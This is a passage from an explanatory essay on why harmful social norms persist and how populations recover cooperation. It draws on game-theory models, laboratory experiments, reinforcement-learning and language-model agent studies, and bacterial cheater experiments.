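When three or more of the other nine agents are moralistic, an agent loses least by joining them. The game then has two stable states, as the stag hunt does. In one, everyone performs the ritual and loses 2 per round, and in the other nobody performs it or loses anything.

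In general, suppose that in a group of n, an agent loses c by following the norm, k by punishing someone and p each time it is punished. If everyone else is moralistic, the agent does better by following the norm when (n − 1)p > c, and by punishing a single offender when (n − 2)p > k. Because the penalties from all the others add up, a punishment can meet both conditions even if it hurts the punisher more than the target. In the group of ten, a punishment that takes 1 from the punisher and only 0.25 from the target would be enough to keep the ritual going.

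Neither condition depends on how the norm affects the group. With the original penalty of 3, even a ritual that reduced each agent's payoff by 26 per round would be stable.

The argument has limits. When everyone complies, there is nobody to punish, so an agent who would no longer punish looks like all the others and gets the same payoff (the last row of the table). Such agents can accumulate unnoticed until too few enforcers remain. Occasional offences prevent this by exposing the agents who don't punish, but each offence causes large losses. If one agent skips the ritual by mistake, it loses 27 and the other nine lose 1 each by punishing it.

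The argument also doesn't explain how the enforcers became common. A lone moralistic agent loses 11 per round, while everyone else loses 3. The same difficulty arises for cooperation. In very large populations, punishment can sustain cooperation once punishers are common, but punishers can't spread when they are rare (Boyd and Matthew, 2007). In a finite population they can take over by chance, but this can take a very long time. A norm that was useful when people began to enforce it would avoid this problem. The argument also requires that agents can't leave the group, since anyone who could live outside it could skip the ritual without being punished.

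The economist George Akerlof described a related trap in 1976, in a model of caste. Anyone who breaks the caste code becomes an outcast, and so does anyone who deals with people who break it. An employer could profit by hiring able workers for jobs the code forbids them, but would lose customers who fear becoming outcasts themselves. The code can survive even if nobody values it, unless enough people break it together that they can trade with one another.

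In a second model, from 1980, Akerlof made the penalty a loss of reputation, which is larger when more people believe in the custom. Belief declines over time if fewer people obey the custom than believe in it. A custom that costs its followers money can persist because widespread obedience maintains belief in it, which keeps the penalty for disobedience high.

### When everyone hides the same opinion

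The agents in the ritual example know how the others will react, but people usually have to guess. Suppose 18 of a group's 20 members would like to drop a custom, but each fears the disapproval of the rest. All 20 comply. Each of the 18 sees 19 others complying, concludes that most of them approve of the custom, and keeps complying.

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a preference that differs from one's private one because of social pressure. This can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group reject a norm but mistakenly believe that most others accept it.

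The 18 members are reasoning badly. If supporters and opponents both comply, a careful observer would learn nothing from compliance about who supports the custom. But careful observers can also keep a false belief. If 90% of the group supported the custom a generation ago and people have since silently changed their minds, an observer who has learned nothing new still believes that 90% support it.

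Hidden opinions and sanctions need different remedies. Telling the 18 members what the others think might be enough to end their custom. But even if the ten enforcers all knew that everyone finds the ritual useless, each would still lose by being the only one to stop.

Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2020), in *'Everybody's doing it'*, tested these two explanations against each other in the laboratory. They varied what participants knew about one another's preferences and found clear support for pluralistic ignorance, because uncertainty about what others wanted was crucial to the persistence of bad norms. The strength of social interactions also affected whether the norms persisted.

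### Groups that kept a norm they had outgrown

Bad norms can also persist when people have good reason to think that others want change. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, the experimenters paired members at random, and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one and at random times, members' payoffs changed so that they earned more from green, until everyone would have been better off if all had chosen green. Everyone knew from the start that this would happen, and how fast.

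Two partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the group chose the other colour. If it is proportional to that share, with a maximum of p, then a member who chooses green when a share q of the group does so pays p(1 − q)² on average, and one who chooses blue pays pq². The difference is p(1 − 2q). Green is therefore the better choice for someone who earns b more from it once

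q > 0.5 − 0.5(b/p),

which is the threshold in the paper. A member may switch earlier in the hope of speeding up the change. In the model of Andreoni and colleagues, someone who expects to bring it forward by γ rounds switches once the share reaches 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)(b/p). With a threshold of 43%, a member would have to expect a gain of just over six rounds to be willing to go first. With a threshold of 30%, one and a half rounds would be enough.

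There were nine versions of the experiment, with six groups in each:

| Version | Threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
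| Reward for the four members who had chosen the winning colour longest | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Public information about typical preferences in each round | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences in round 14 | 43% | 5 of 6 |

The version in which members set the penalty comes closest to a population that enforces a norm it would rather drop. Members could have made change easier by choosing low penalties, but they raised them over time. According to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a summary by the experimenters, those who still preferred blue chose high penalties first, and members who already preferred green then did the same to prevent the losses that attempts at change were causing. Andreoni and colleagues also found that members were especially likely to raise the penalty after losing a lot from mismatches themselves. Even without a rule about punishing non-punishers,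 people hurt by a messy transition can end up defending the old norm when they would prefer the new one.

Participants had some reason to dislike transitions. Even in groups that changed, most of those who started the change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout. The small groups had the lowest average earnings because their transitions took longest. Abandoning a bad norm can leave a population worse off for quite a while, and the experiment ended before many of the early movers could recover their losses.

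Lowering the penalty or raising the benefit worked well, as the model predicts. More surprisingly, the poll and the public information worked nearly as well without changing any payoffs. The working paper counts nine successes out of twelve for these two versions, while VoxEU reports ten. Members already knew that most of the group would come to prefer green, so the information can't have taught them much about preferences. It probably made them more confident that others would act at the same time. Fast feedback had the opposite effect in most groups because it quickly showed potential leaders that almost everyone was still choosing blue.

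Andreoni and colleagues report that their model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions, with change likely below a threshold of about 35% and unlikely above it. That cutoff isn't fixed, since 16 of the 36 groups with a threshold of exactly 43% changed. The model can account for this by assuming that the poll and the other measures raised γ, but the experimenters inferred the size of the increase from the outcomes, so the increase doesn't independently explain those outcomes.

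### Paying to make others waste money

Another experiment, at Monash University in Melbourne, tested whether people would use punishment to enforce behaviour that makes their group poorer. Groups of four played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each player received 30 units and could contribute up to 20. Unusually for such a game, each unit contributed returned only 0.8 units in total, 0.2 to each player, so contributing left both the contributor and the group as a whole poorer.

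Without punishment, players contributed an average of 0.7 units per round. When players could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another player, contributions averaged 3.4. In a milder version, where contributions neither helped nor harmed the group as a whole, punishment raised them from 1.6 to 5.6. High contributors did most of the punishing and low contributors received most of it.

In the harmful version of the game, the penalties used to enforce the norm seem to have reduced earnings more than the norm itself did. The reported loss from punishment is 10.8 units per player over the whole game. That exactly equals the waste from the extra contributions (2.7 units per round for 20 rounds, of which a fifth disappears), so it leaves out the earnings destroyed by the penalties. Groups apparently handed out an average of 39 penalty points in the first 19 rounds. Each point destroyed 4 units, which reduced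 earnings by another 39 units per player on average, though by only 12 in the median group.

Players couldn't sanction people who didn't punish, because they saw one another's contributions but not who had punished whom, and their labels changed every round. Yet 72% of the players who could punish did so at least once. So people will enforce a wasteful norm without the threat that Boyd and Richerson's argument relies on. Some may have had a selfish motive, because each player benefits when others contribute. A player who spends 1 unit on punishment and so gets another player to contribute 10 more units receives 2 units back. But in a survey after the game, players mostly mentioned fairness and raising contributions, and hardly any mentioned personal benefit.

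It is less clear that these players wanted to drop the norm. In a follow-up, 115 people rated how appropriate each contribution was, and more than half rated contributing nothing as "very inappropriate". But they were paid for giving the most common answer, so the ratings show what they thought others believed, and pluralistic ignorance distorts those beliefs about others. Among those who read the record of a real game with punishment, people who saw more punishment condemned zero contributions more strongly. Punishment may therefore maintain both compliance with the norm and the appearance that people approve of it.

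### The same sanctions also support good norms

Punishment also enforces norms that help everyone. It reliably raises contributions in ordinary public goods games, where contributing benefits the group. Boyd and Richerson's conditions apply equally to a useless ritual and to a rule against overfishing, so punishment can sustain either one.

Weakening sanctions is therefore risky as a general remedy. In the colour experiment, a lower penalty helped groups because green was a stable state that everyone eventually preferred. In the donation game, removing a fine on defection would give each cooperator a reason to defect.

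A player may gain enough from another's cooperation to make punishing worthwhile even without any further threat, although Henrich and Boyd, citing the 1992 paper, say that such punishment can't exceed a modest frequency. But nobody gains from another agent's useless ritual, so nobody has that reason to enforce it. Members who benefit from a bad norm, such as the contributions at Monash, can still have that reason.

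Researchers dispute how much any of this matters outside the laboratory. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments, but argues that neither ethnographic evidence on decentralised punishment nor the history of shared resources supports the broader claim that it sustains cooperation in real societies. If he is right, costly punishment by individuals is also a doubtful explanation for many harmful customs. His argument is weaker against sanctions that demand little of the enforcer, such as gossip or refusing to trade.

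### Do artificial agents enforce pointless rules?

Learning agents can pick up the habit of punishing. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning to train agents to collect berries. The berries came in 24 colours, and each berry was worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, and 100 time steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. The delay made it hard for agents to learn which colour was poisonous.

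In one version, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent in a way that only others could see. If an agent hit a marked agent with a beam, the target lost 35 points and the shooter gained a net 15. A shooter who hit an unmarked agent lost 20. This taboo helped the agents, who could learn to avoid the poison without understanding what it did. Another version added a "silly rule", a taboo on a harmless berry. With both taboos, agents learned to punish and comply faster and more stably, and did better in the middle stages of training. Köster and colleagues had expected this because a second taboo gives agents more chances to practise punishing.

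An arbitrary rule can thus be useful to a population that is still learning to enforce a valuable one. The rule does these agents very little harm, since there are 22 other harmless berries to eat. The game also rewards agents for correct punishment, which removes the problem that Boyd and Richerson's moralistic strategy was meant to solve. The same reward would presumably make agents enforce a much more harmful taboo. Even with no other berry in reach, a healthy agent does better not to eat a forbidden one if the chance of punishment is above 4/35, or about 11%.

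The evidence for language models is more indirect. Shymanski and colleagues cite Ashery and colleagues (2025), who found that populations of language-model agents spontaneously formed shared conventions and that committed minorities could overturn them. Those are conventions in the narrower sense, which need no sanctions. The agents that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied could punish one another, and o3-mini did so often at high reasoning effort, but the contributions in that game benefited the group. Neither experiment tested whether language models would punish one another into keeping a harmful norm. A simple test would be to run a version of the Monash game with language-model players, ideally also asking each model privately what it thought of the norm.

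## Why undoing the cause does not undo the change

When the new link closes, Braess's eighteen drivers go back to their old delay. Other populations can stay worse off after the cause is removed. Suppose stag hunters who always make the better choice become careless for a while and then careful again. The payoffs never change, and the hunters end up with the same decision rule they started with. But even if they all hunted stag before the careless period, they may all hunt hare afterwards.

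### A careless spell

When a share x of the population hunts stag, stag has an average advantage of 2.5x − 1.5 over hare. A standard way to model carelessness is to let the probability of choosing stag rise smoothly with this advantage. The population is then at rest when

x = 1 / (1 + e^(−(2.5x − 1.5)/d)).

Here d is the exploration rate, in the same units as the payoffs. An agent who would gain d from the better option chooses it about 73% of the time, and as d approaches zero, agents always choose the better option. The share x appears on both sides of the equation because x depends on the payoffs, which depend on x. When d is small, the equation has three solutions. Two are stable, and the one between them is a tipping point that separates their basins of attraction.

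| Exploration rate | Upper stable share | Tipping point | Lower stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 64.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 94.8% | 70.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.36 | 85.2% | 79.6% | 1.7% |
| 0.4 | – | – | 2.7% |
| 1 | – | – | 34.7% |

If everyone starts out hunting stag and d rises slowly, little happens at first. When d reaches about 0.363, the upper stable share and the tipping point meet at 82%, and at higher rates neither exists. The only stable share left is close to 2%, so the population falls to it, and the average payoff drops from about 2.4 to 1.5. When d is lowered again to 0.36, the share of stag hunters is 1.7%, compared with 85% at the same rate on the way up, and when d reaches zero nobody hunts stag.

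The upper state vanishes at what mathematicians call a saddle-node bifurcation, a point where a small change in conditions makes a stable and an unstable resting point merge and disappear. An agent who switches from stag to hare makes stag slightly less attractive to everyone else, so others may follow. At an exploration rate of 0.2, if one agent in a hundred leaves, the lower payoff drives away only about 0.09 more, and the decline soon stops. At 0.363, each departure causes another, and the decline continues until almost everyone has left.

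Hysteresis means that a present state depends on past conditions. In this example, more exploration can't repair the damage that exploration did. Even if d rises without limit, the share of stag hunters only approaches one half. It stays below one half because hare would still have the higher payoff if exactly half the population hunted stag. When the agents become careful again, they return to stag only if more than 60% of them are already hunting it, and fewer than half are.

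Changes in payoffs can have the same effect. If d stays at 0.3 and the value of a shared stag falls from 3 to below about 2.88, a loss of about 4%, the upper state disappears and the population collapses. Restoring the value to 3 leaves the share of stag hunters at 0.7%. The lower state disappears only when a shared stag is worth more than about 17, so reversing the collapse by payoffs alone requires a nearly sixfold increase.

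Hysteresis doesn't occur in the one-shot donation game. If cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1, the share of cooperators at exploration rate d is 1/(1 + e^(1/d)), so each rate gives only one share. Cooperation rises to 27% when d is raised to 1, and all agents defect again when d returns to zero. Hysteresis needs at least two stable states, so it can't explain why cooperation fails to return in a game where defection is always better. Repeated play can create a second stable state. The next section covers learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including a theorem on gradient learners that don't recover.

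### What exploration selects

Leonardos and Piliouras studied this process in agents that use a smooth version of Q-learning, which favours actions with higher estimated rewards. Their main theorem is that temporarily increasing exploration can raise or lower every agent's eventual payoff by any factor.

The losses come from a two-player stag hunt. Two stag hunters get 100 each, two hare hunters get 2 each, and when the two choose differently, the hare hunter gets 99 and the stag hunter gets 0. The border between the basins is at two thirds of agents hunting stag. It stays there if 100 and 99 become 1,000,000 and 999,999, because a stag hunter who switches alone still loses only 1. With either set of payoffs, the better state disappears at an exploration rate of about 0.32. Raising both payoffs equally therefore doesn't protect the better state, and the same period of high exploration makes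 each agent lose 999,998 instead of 98.

Leonardos and Piliouras turn the losses into gains by raising the payoff of a lone stag hunter from 0 to 1.5. This shifts the border to one third, and a period of exploration now moves agents who were stuck at a payoff of 2 to the outcome with a payoff of 100.

Heavy exploration pushes everyone towards choosing each action half the time. When it ends, the agents move towards the action that is best against partners who choose that way, which leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras show that this happens in two-action coordination games whenever the agents' interests are sufficiently aligned, even if the other equilibrium pays more. It also happens when agents explore a lot at first and then gradually stop, as learning algorithms are commonly trained to do. In the stag hunt, this schedule led the agents to choose hare from every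 starting point tested.

One agent's exploration can be enough to cause a collapse. In the stag hunt, if only one agent explores, its exploration rate must exceed about 2.5, nearly seven times the rate that causes collapse when both explore equally. The explorer then hunts hare more than 40% of the time, so its partner switches to hare, and the explorer eventually follows. But these games have only two players, so one agent is half the population. Among a thousand agents who meet at random, one explorer would hardly change anyone's payoff.

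The result is less definite when agents prefer different equilibria. In the game Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same action, but each prefers a different one. After a period of exploration, they may return to their original equilibrium or end up at the other one, depending on how strongly and when each agent explored.

With more actions, the amount of exploration matters too. In a game where two agents had to match on one of ten actions, strong exploration brought every simulated pair to the best match, worth 10. Milder exploration left the average at about 8.6. In a different ten-action game, every pair ended at a value of about 9.6 out of 10, including pairs that had started close to the best outcome. So exploration can erase the effects of a good history as well as a bad one. The theorem on unlimited gains and losses shows what is possible in games chosen for the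 purpose, so we can infer little from it about how large the effect usually is.

### The most profitable price

Optimisation can also bring agents close to a collapse. Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, illustrates this with a restaurant that people like better when it is full.

Suppose 100 people value a restaurant's food at between £0 and £10, spread evenly. Each also values the company of other customers, at £30 when the restaurant is full and proportionally less when it is emptier. As long as it is full, even the least keen customer will pay £30. At £31, the ten least keen stay away. With 90 customers, the company is worth only £27, so everyone who values the food at less than £4 also stays away. That leaves 60 customers and company worth £18, and now nobody will pay £31.

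Going back to £30 doesn't refill the restaurant, since nobody values the food alone at more than £10. The owner has to charge less than £10 to attract the first few customers, who then attract the rest. At any price between £10 and £30, the restaurant can be full or empty, depending on its history.

The owner's most profitable price is £30, exactly at what Bouchaud calls a cliff-edge. He points out that there is no early warning. Attendance is 100% at £10, £20 and £30, so an owner who looks only at the number of customers can't tell a safe price from a dangerous one. Charging £27 would give up a tenth of the revenue but leave some room for a mistake, or for customers who come to care less about company.

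Some collapses do give warning. Bouchaud explains that as a system approaches an ordinary loss of stability, its fluctuations grow and it recovers from them more slowly. For example, if the careless stag hunters all respond to the previous round, a small disturbance shrinks to 9% of its size after one round at an exploration rate of 0.2, but only to 88% at 0.36. Someone tracking how quickly the population recovered from small shocks would see the collapse coming while 85% of the agents were still hunting stag.

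The restaurant has a single optimiser, the owner, but Bouchaud also describes a supply-chain model in which many firms keep stocks of parts as insurance against shortages. Stocks cost money, so competition pushes each firm to hold less. Below a critical level, one firm's shortage causes shortages at others and they spread through the whole economy. Just above that level, crises are so rare that firms feel safe cutting further. The model explains well how individual improvement can bring a population close to a threshold, but it doesn't by itself show hysteresis, because the shortages might end once firms rebuilt their stocks. Bouchaud calls all these models toy models that show what could happen, and says there is no "smoking gun" in the data.

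### The same cost, twice

People in a laboratory show hysteresis, though less than the theory suggests. In *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2011; journal version 2015), Romero used a version of the lowest-effort game that van Huyck and colleagues had run with larger groups. He divided 128 students into 32 groups of four, who stayed together for 60 rounds. In each round, everyone chose high or low effort, and a single low choice gave the whole group the low result. Players learned only the group's result.

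Romero varied the cost of effort. At his middle cost, 0.5, a player who chose high effort got $3.00 if the other three did too and lost $1.50 if any of them didn't. A player who chose low effort got $0.75. If the others choose independently, high effort is the better choice only if each of them is more than about 79% likely to choose it. Whatever the others do, low effort is best at a cost above 1 and high effort is best at a cost below 0.

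In half the groups, the cost started below 0, rose above 1 and came back down. In the other half it did the reverse. Every group therefore passed through the middle cost twice, for three rounds each time:

| Path of the cost | Rounds with high group effort, first pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Low, high, low | 85% | 56% |
| High, low, high | 13% | 69% |

On the first pass, groups with identical payoffs made high effort 85% of the time in one set and 13% in the other. The first row tests whether a temporary deterioration does lasting harm. It did some, since high effort fell from 85% of rounds to 56%, but groups still reached that level without outside help. The second row shows that a temporary cut in the cost can leave a lasting improvement, which is the basis for using hysteresis on purpose.

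That partial recovery is more than Romero's model predicts. In the model, players stay near their current equilibrium for as long as it exists. When the cost is above 1, low effort is the only equilibrium, so a group whose cost falls from there should stay stuck at low effort, whatever it did earlier. Yet as the cost fell, groups that had previously coordinated on high effort did so again 56% of the time, while groups that had never had the chance reached high effort 13% of the time. The successful groups had also played more rounds by then, so practice may explain part of the gap. A natural explanation for the rest is that players remembered that high effort had worked and expected the others to remember it too.

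If so, losing a behaviour is different from losing the knowledge that it works. The stag hunters in the equation have no memory beyond the current payoffs, so their loss of the behaviour is final. But people who still trust one another to return to it may do so if trying again looks worthwhile even briefly.

### When nobody offers any more

That trust can itself disappear. *Absorbing phase transition in a queueing model of coupled adaptive agents* (Vazquez, 2026) models two agents who each choose at every step between a private task and a joint one, such as a meeting, that takes place only if both choose it. In the version Vazquez simulated most, private tasks are worth 0.5 on average and the joint task is worth about 0.84 to each agent. An agent who offers the joint task and gets no response wastes the step and loses a further 0.35. Each agent therefore estimates how often the other makes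 offers, and makes fewer itself when the estimate is low. If the estimate falls below about 29%, the agent stops making offers, except for random ones in 1% of steps.

The game has the structure of a stag hunt, and its cooperative state also disappears in a saddle-node bifurcation, at a joint payoff of about 0.833. Vazquez ran 140 simulations just above that value. In 93 of them the two agents spent most of their time cooperating, and in 45 they spent most of it apart. The first 10,000 steps barely predicted which outcome a pair would reach, so collapse was a constant small risk rather than the result of a bad start. None of the 45 collapsed pairs recovered when left alone. The share of pairs that collapsed does not indicate how common collapse would be elsewhere, because the joint payoff was so close to the critical value.

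Once both agents have withdrawn, each sees the other making offers about 1% of the time and correctly concludes that an offer would be wasted. Neither makes a long series of offers, so neither learns that the other would respond to one. Both know what the joint task is worth, but they have lost the evidence that their partner would join in.

Vazquez then let one agent in each collapsed pair take into account that its offers would raise its partner's estimate. When this agent considered only one unanswered offer at a time, 16 of the 45 pairs recovered, and giving both agents this ability did no better. In further tests, every collapsed pair recovered if the agent could commit to a long series of offers and cared enough about the future to do so. Neither condition made a difference without the other.

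How long an agent must keep making offers before the effort is worthwhile depends on how fast agents forget. Vazquez measures this in memory times, where one memory time is how long the weight of an old observation takes to fall to 37%. The agent needs about 0.74 memory times, which is 148 steps with a memory of 200 steps. Its partner starts to respond after about 69 steps, when the partner's estimate passes 29%. The agent must also look ahead at least 1.5 memory times, or 300 steps. The effort required doesn't keep growing as the agents become more pessimistic, because an estimate can't fall below zero and old disappointments fade at a fixed rate.

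The agent that restores cooperation benefits less than its partner. It earns 0.62 to 0.70 per step, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for the partner, because it makes the offers that go unanswered. Both earn more than the 0.5 they would earn alone, so a patient agent has reason to go first. But it would earn even more if the other went first, which could leave two patient agents waiting for each other.

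This remedy works only because a partner who has withdrawn can still see the offers it doesn't answer. In another set of simulations, Vazquez hid each agent's behaviour except when the two agents met, and made opportunities to meet rare. Agents who counted every silent step as a refusal often stopped cooperating, especially those with long memories, which filled up with silent steps. A population can therefore lose cooperation without anyone having refused. Agents who changed their estimate only when they observed new behaviour kept cooperating at every setting he tried.

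The recovery results are for pairs, and larger groups look more fragile. When an activity needed three participants, simulated groups collapsed within a few thousand steps, even though cooperation is a stable state in the equations. Once one member's doubts led it to withdraw, the other two saw no meetings and withdrew as well. Vazquez didn't test whether a single persistent member could get such a group cooperating again.

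### When there is nothing left to restore

Neither memory nor persistence helps if the decline has used up what the better state depended on or, in the most extreme case, wiped out the population itself. A fishing community whose members remember how to fish sustainably, and trust each other to do it, still can't if the fish are gone.

When a population adapts in a way that destroys its own ability to persist, biologists call it evolutionary suicide. *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* describes how this can happen among soil microbes that release enzymes to break down organic matter. The nutrients this frees are available to all the microbes, but each microbe uses its own resources to make enzymes. In a large, isolated population, a mutant that makes slightly less enzyme therefore grows faster than the rest, whatever the current level of production. Selection lowers production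 step by step until it reaches a threshold below which the population can't survive. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* explains that models of evolutionary suicide often involve a saddle-node bifurcation like the one in the stag hunt, except that the state on the other side is extinction. It adds that ecologists have found evolutionary suicide in many models but have rarely studied it in real organisms.

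Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer ran one of the few experiments on this, using the soil bacterium Myxococcus xanthus. When these bacteria starve, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority turn into hardy spores, and the others die or remain ordinary cells. The experiment, which *MyxoEE-2* summarises, used three strains of "cheaters" that couldn't make the signal molecules this process requires. They formed few or no spores on their own, but when mixed with normal cells they used those cells' signals and formed more than their share. Each population began with 1% cheaters and went through five cycles of growth in a rich broth followed by five days of starvation.

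Cheaters gain an advantage in each round of starvation, but as they become more common, fewer cells are left to make the signals. In some populations this led to a crash. If no spores survive a crash, fresh broth won't bring the population back, even though it supplies everything the bacteria had at the start.

In other mixtures, some cheaters coexisted with cooperators for a long time, and sometimes a crash wiped out the cheaters that had caused it while cooperators survived. Live Science's *Starving Bacteria Cooperate to Make 'Superstrain'* reports that most of the mixed populations died out, which is a stronger claim than the MyxoEE-2 summary makes. A later paper on the same species, *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, says more cautiously that cheaters have repeatedly spread in laboratory experiments, "in some cases" causing large crashes and even extinctions.

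Extinction doesn't require cheaters either. *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium* (Fiegna and Velicer, 2005) describes experiments on nine natural strains that could all form spores on their own. When the researchers starved them together in every possible pair, the strains in most pairs harmed each other and produced fewer spores in total, and some populations died out. These strains were attacking one another, so their losses are more like those from a conflict than the slow loss of cooperation in the soil model.

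One population in the cheater experiment recovered after a crash when a descendant of the cheaters regained the ability to form spores by itself. The researchers named this strain Phoenix. *Divergence of functional effects among bacterial sRNA paralogs* traces the change to a single mutation, which disabled a small RNA molecule that had been blocking development. The cheater strain differed from its cooperative ancestor by 14 mutations, and Phoenix kept all 14 and added a fifteenth. Phoenix produced more spores than either of the original strains and displaced the original cooperators, and its cheating parent strain could no longer exploit it.

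## Which learning populations recover cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The Phoenix bacteria recovered through a new mutation, but a population of learners can sometimes recover because some members have kept a habit that the rest have lost. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations of the repeated donation game, varied learning speeds lead to cooperation in this way.

### When cooperating pays

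Each agent uses a reactive strategy, which responds only to the partner's last move. Its reciprocity, p, is the probability that it cooperates after the partner cooperates, and its forgiveness, q, is the probability that it cooperates after the partner defects. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, has p = 1 and q = 0. Generous tit-for-tat also has p = 1, but its q is above 0, so it forgives some defections. Wolfe and Plotkin keep both probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 to allow for occasional errors, so even an agent that defects as often as possible cooperates about once in a thousand rounds.

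Suppose an agent cooperates in a share x of rounds over the long run, and its partner has reciprocity p and forgiveness q. The partner then cooperates in a share

px + q(1 − x) = q + (p − q)x

of rounds. With a cost of c and a benefit of b, the agent's average payoff is

b[q + (p − q)x] − cx = bq + [b(p − q) − c]x.

The payoff rises with x only if the partner's p − q is larger than c/b, which is 0.5 in the main simulations (b = 1, c = 0.5). Against a partner with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, an agent that cooperates in 10 more rounds out of 100 loses 5 and gains 7. If the partner's forgiveness, q, is 0.6 instead, the agent still loses 5 but gains only 3. Unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors both have a p − q of zero, so neither gives its partners a reason to cooperate.

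### The collapse of forgiveness

The main simulations have 2,500 agents with random initial values of p and q. At every step, each agent plays all the others, then shifts its strategy in the direction that would raise its average payoff fastest, by a distance proportional to its learning rate. In one population, every agent has a learning rate of 0.2, while in the other the rates range from 0.01 to 0.39 and average 0.2.

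Only about one in eight initial strategies has a p − q above 0.5, so cooperating rarely raises an agent's payoff, and all agents start to lower their reciprocity and forgiveness. In both populations, forgiveness falls to its minimum and the average payoff drops from about 0.25 to close to zero.

After that, the populations diverge. The agents with equal learning rates all become unconditional defectors and earn 0.0005 each. Those with varied rates move to generous tit-for-tat, with p at its maximum and q near 0.5. If they all played exactly that strategy, each would earn 0.499, almost as much as the 0.4995 from unconditional cooperation.

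Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the populations' different outcomes to how reciprocity is spread among the agents when forgiveness runs out. The population with varied learning rates still recovered when they switched it to equal, sufficiently low rates at that point, and the equal-rate population still ended in defection when they switched it to varied rates. Variation in learning rates therefore matters during the collapse, not during the recovery.

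The equal-rate population actually had the higher average reciprocity at that moment, but its most reciprocal agents were less reciprocal than those in the other population. The formula above shows why the top of the range matters so much. If two agents both have the minimum forgiveness and the same reciprocity, they cooperate this often:

| Reciprocity of both agents | Share of rounds in which each cooperates |
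|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% |

Without forgiveness, a single defection can end cooperation for a long time, so only near-perfect reciprocators gain much from one another. These reciprocators also do better by forgiving more, because their partners' p − q is close to 1. In the simulation, they began forgiving more before the pure defectors had moved, and the defectors followed later. At step 4,500, every agent in the varied population still had the minimum forgiveness. By step 5,800, all had reached the maximum reciprocity and forgave 41% of defections on average.

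Wolfe and Plotkin also prove that a population moves to tit-for-tat if forgiveness stays at its minimum and the population contains enough reciprocity. In a population of only near-perfect reciprocators and pure defectors, slightly more than a third reciprocators is enough. But forgiveness doesn't stay at its minimum, and the simulated population started forgiving before it met the reciprocity condition, so the theorem doesn't fully explain its recovery. The matching condition for a move to universal defection doesn't require forgiveness to stay at its minimum, and the equal-rate population met it by step 1,900.

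### What slow learners keep

Among defectors, an agent's reciprocity hardly affects its payoff, because its partners cooperate in only one round in a thousand. Its forgiveness affects its payoff in the other 999, so a learner surrounded by defectors loses forgiveness 999 times as fast as reciprocity. Earlier in the collapse, when partners still cooperate often, it loses much of both.

If all agents learn at the same speed, they go through that early phase together, and even those that started with high reciprocity lose much of it. If speeds vary, the fast learners become defectors while the slow ones have barely changed. By the time the slow learners stop forgiving, almost everyone around them defects, so they have little reason to stop reciprocating too.

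Slow learners can only preserve reciprocity that already exists. If every agent starts as an unconditional defector, nobody gains by cooperating more, and the population keeps defecting whatever its learning rates. Always defecting is therefore a trap, like hunting hare in the stag hunt. The varied population escapes because some of its members never fully become unconditional defectors.

### A disturbance of one part in a million

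When everyone plays generous tit-for-tat, p − q is exactly c/b. The term with x drops out of the payoff formula, so an agent neither gains nor loses by changing its strategy. If everyone becomes slightly too forgiving, p − q falls below c/b, and each agent earns more by cooperating less.

Wolfe and Plotkin prove that a population can't return to generous tit-for-tat from such a disturbance under these conditions:

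- All agents have the same strategy after the disturbance, with p − q below c/b.
- All have the same learning rate, and it is no larger than (1 − c/b)²/b. That limit is 0.25 in the main simulations, where the rate is 0.2.

The proof works because each agent's partners are exactly like itself. As long as p − q is below the threshold, every agent lowers both p and q, but a return to cooperation would require p to rise. The difference p − q can grow if q falls faster than p, but the limit on the learning rate prevents any step from taking it past the threshold. In one simulation, raising every agent's forgiveness by a millionth sent a population with equal learning rates into defection. A population with varied rates recovered from the same disturbance.

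The theorem doesn't cover disturbances that affect agents differently, so Wolfe and Plotkin simulated those in 500 populations with equal learning rates and 500 with varied rates, each with 250 agents. They picked a random share of the agents, from 1% to all of them, and moved each one a random distance of up to 0.01 in a random direction. Every agent returned to maximum reciprocity in the populations with varied rates, and none did in those with equal rates. This is strong evidence about small shocks, but a large shock could have a different effect, especially if it destroyed the reciprocity of the slow learners.

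Even the varied population is slow to settle. When the main run ended after 25,000 steps, one agent was still exploiting the others' forgiveness, and the rest had been adjusting to it. Wolfe and Plotkin continued with a weighted sample of 125 agents for ten billion more updates, with learning rates a hundred times higher. The sample kept moving closer to generous tit-for-tat but never reached it exactly.

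### Noise and numbers

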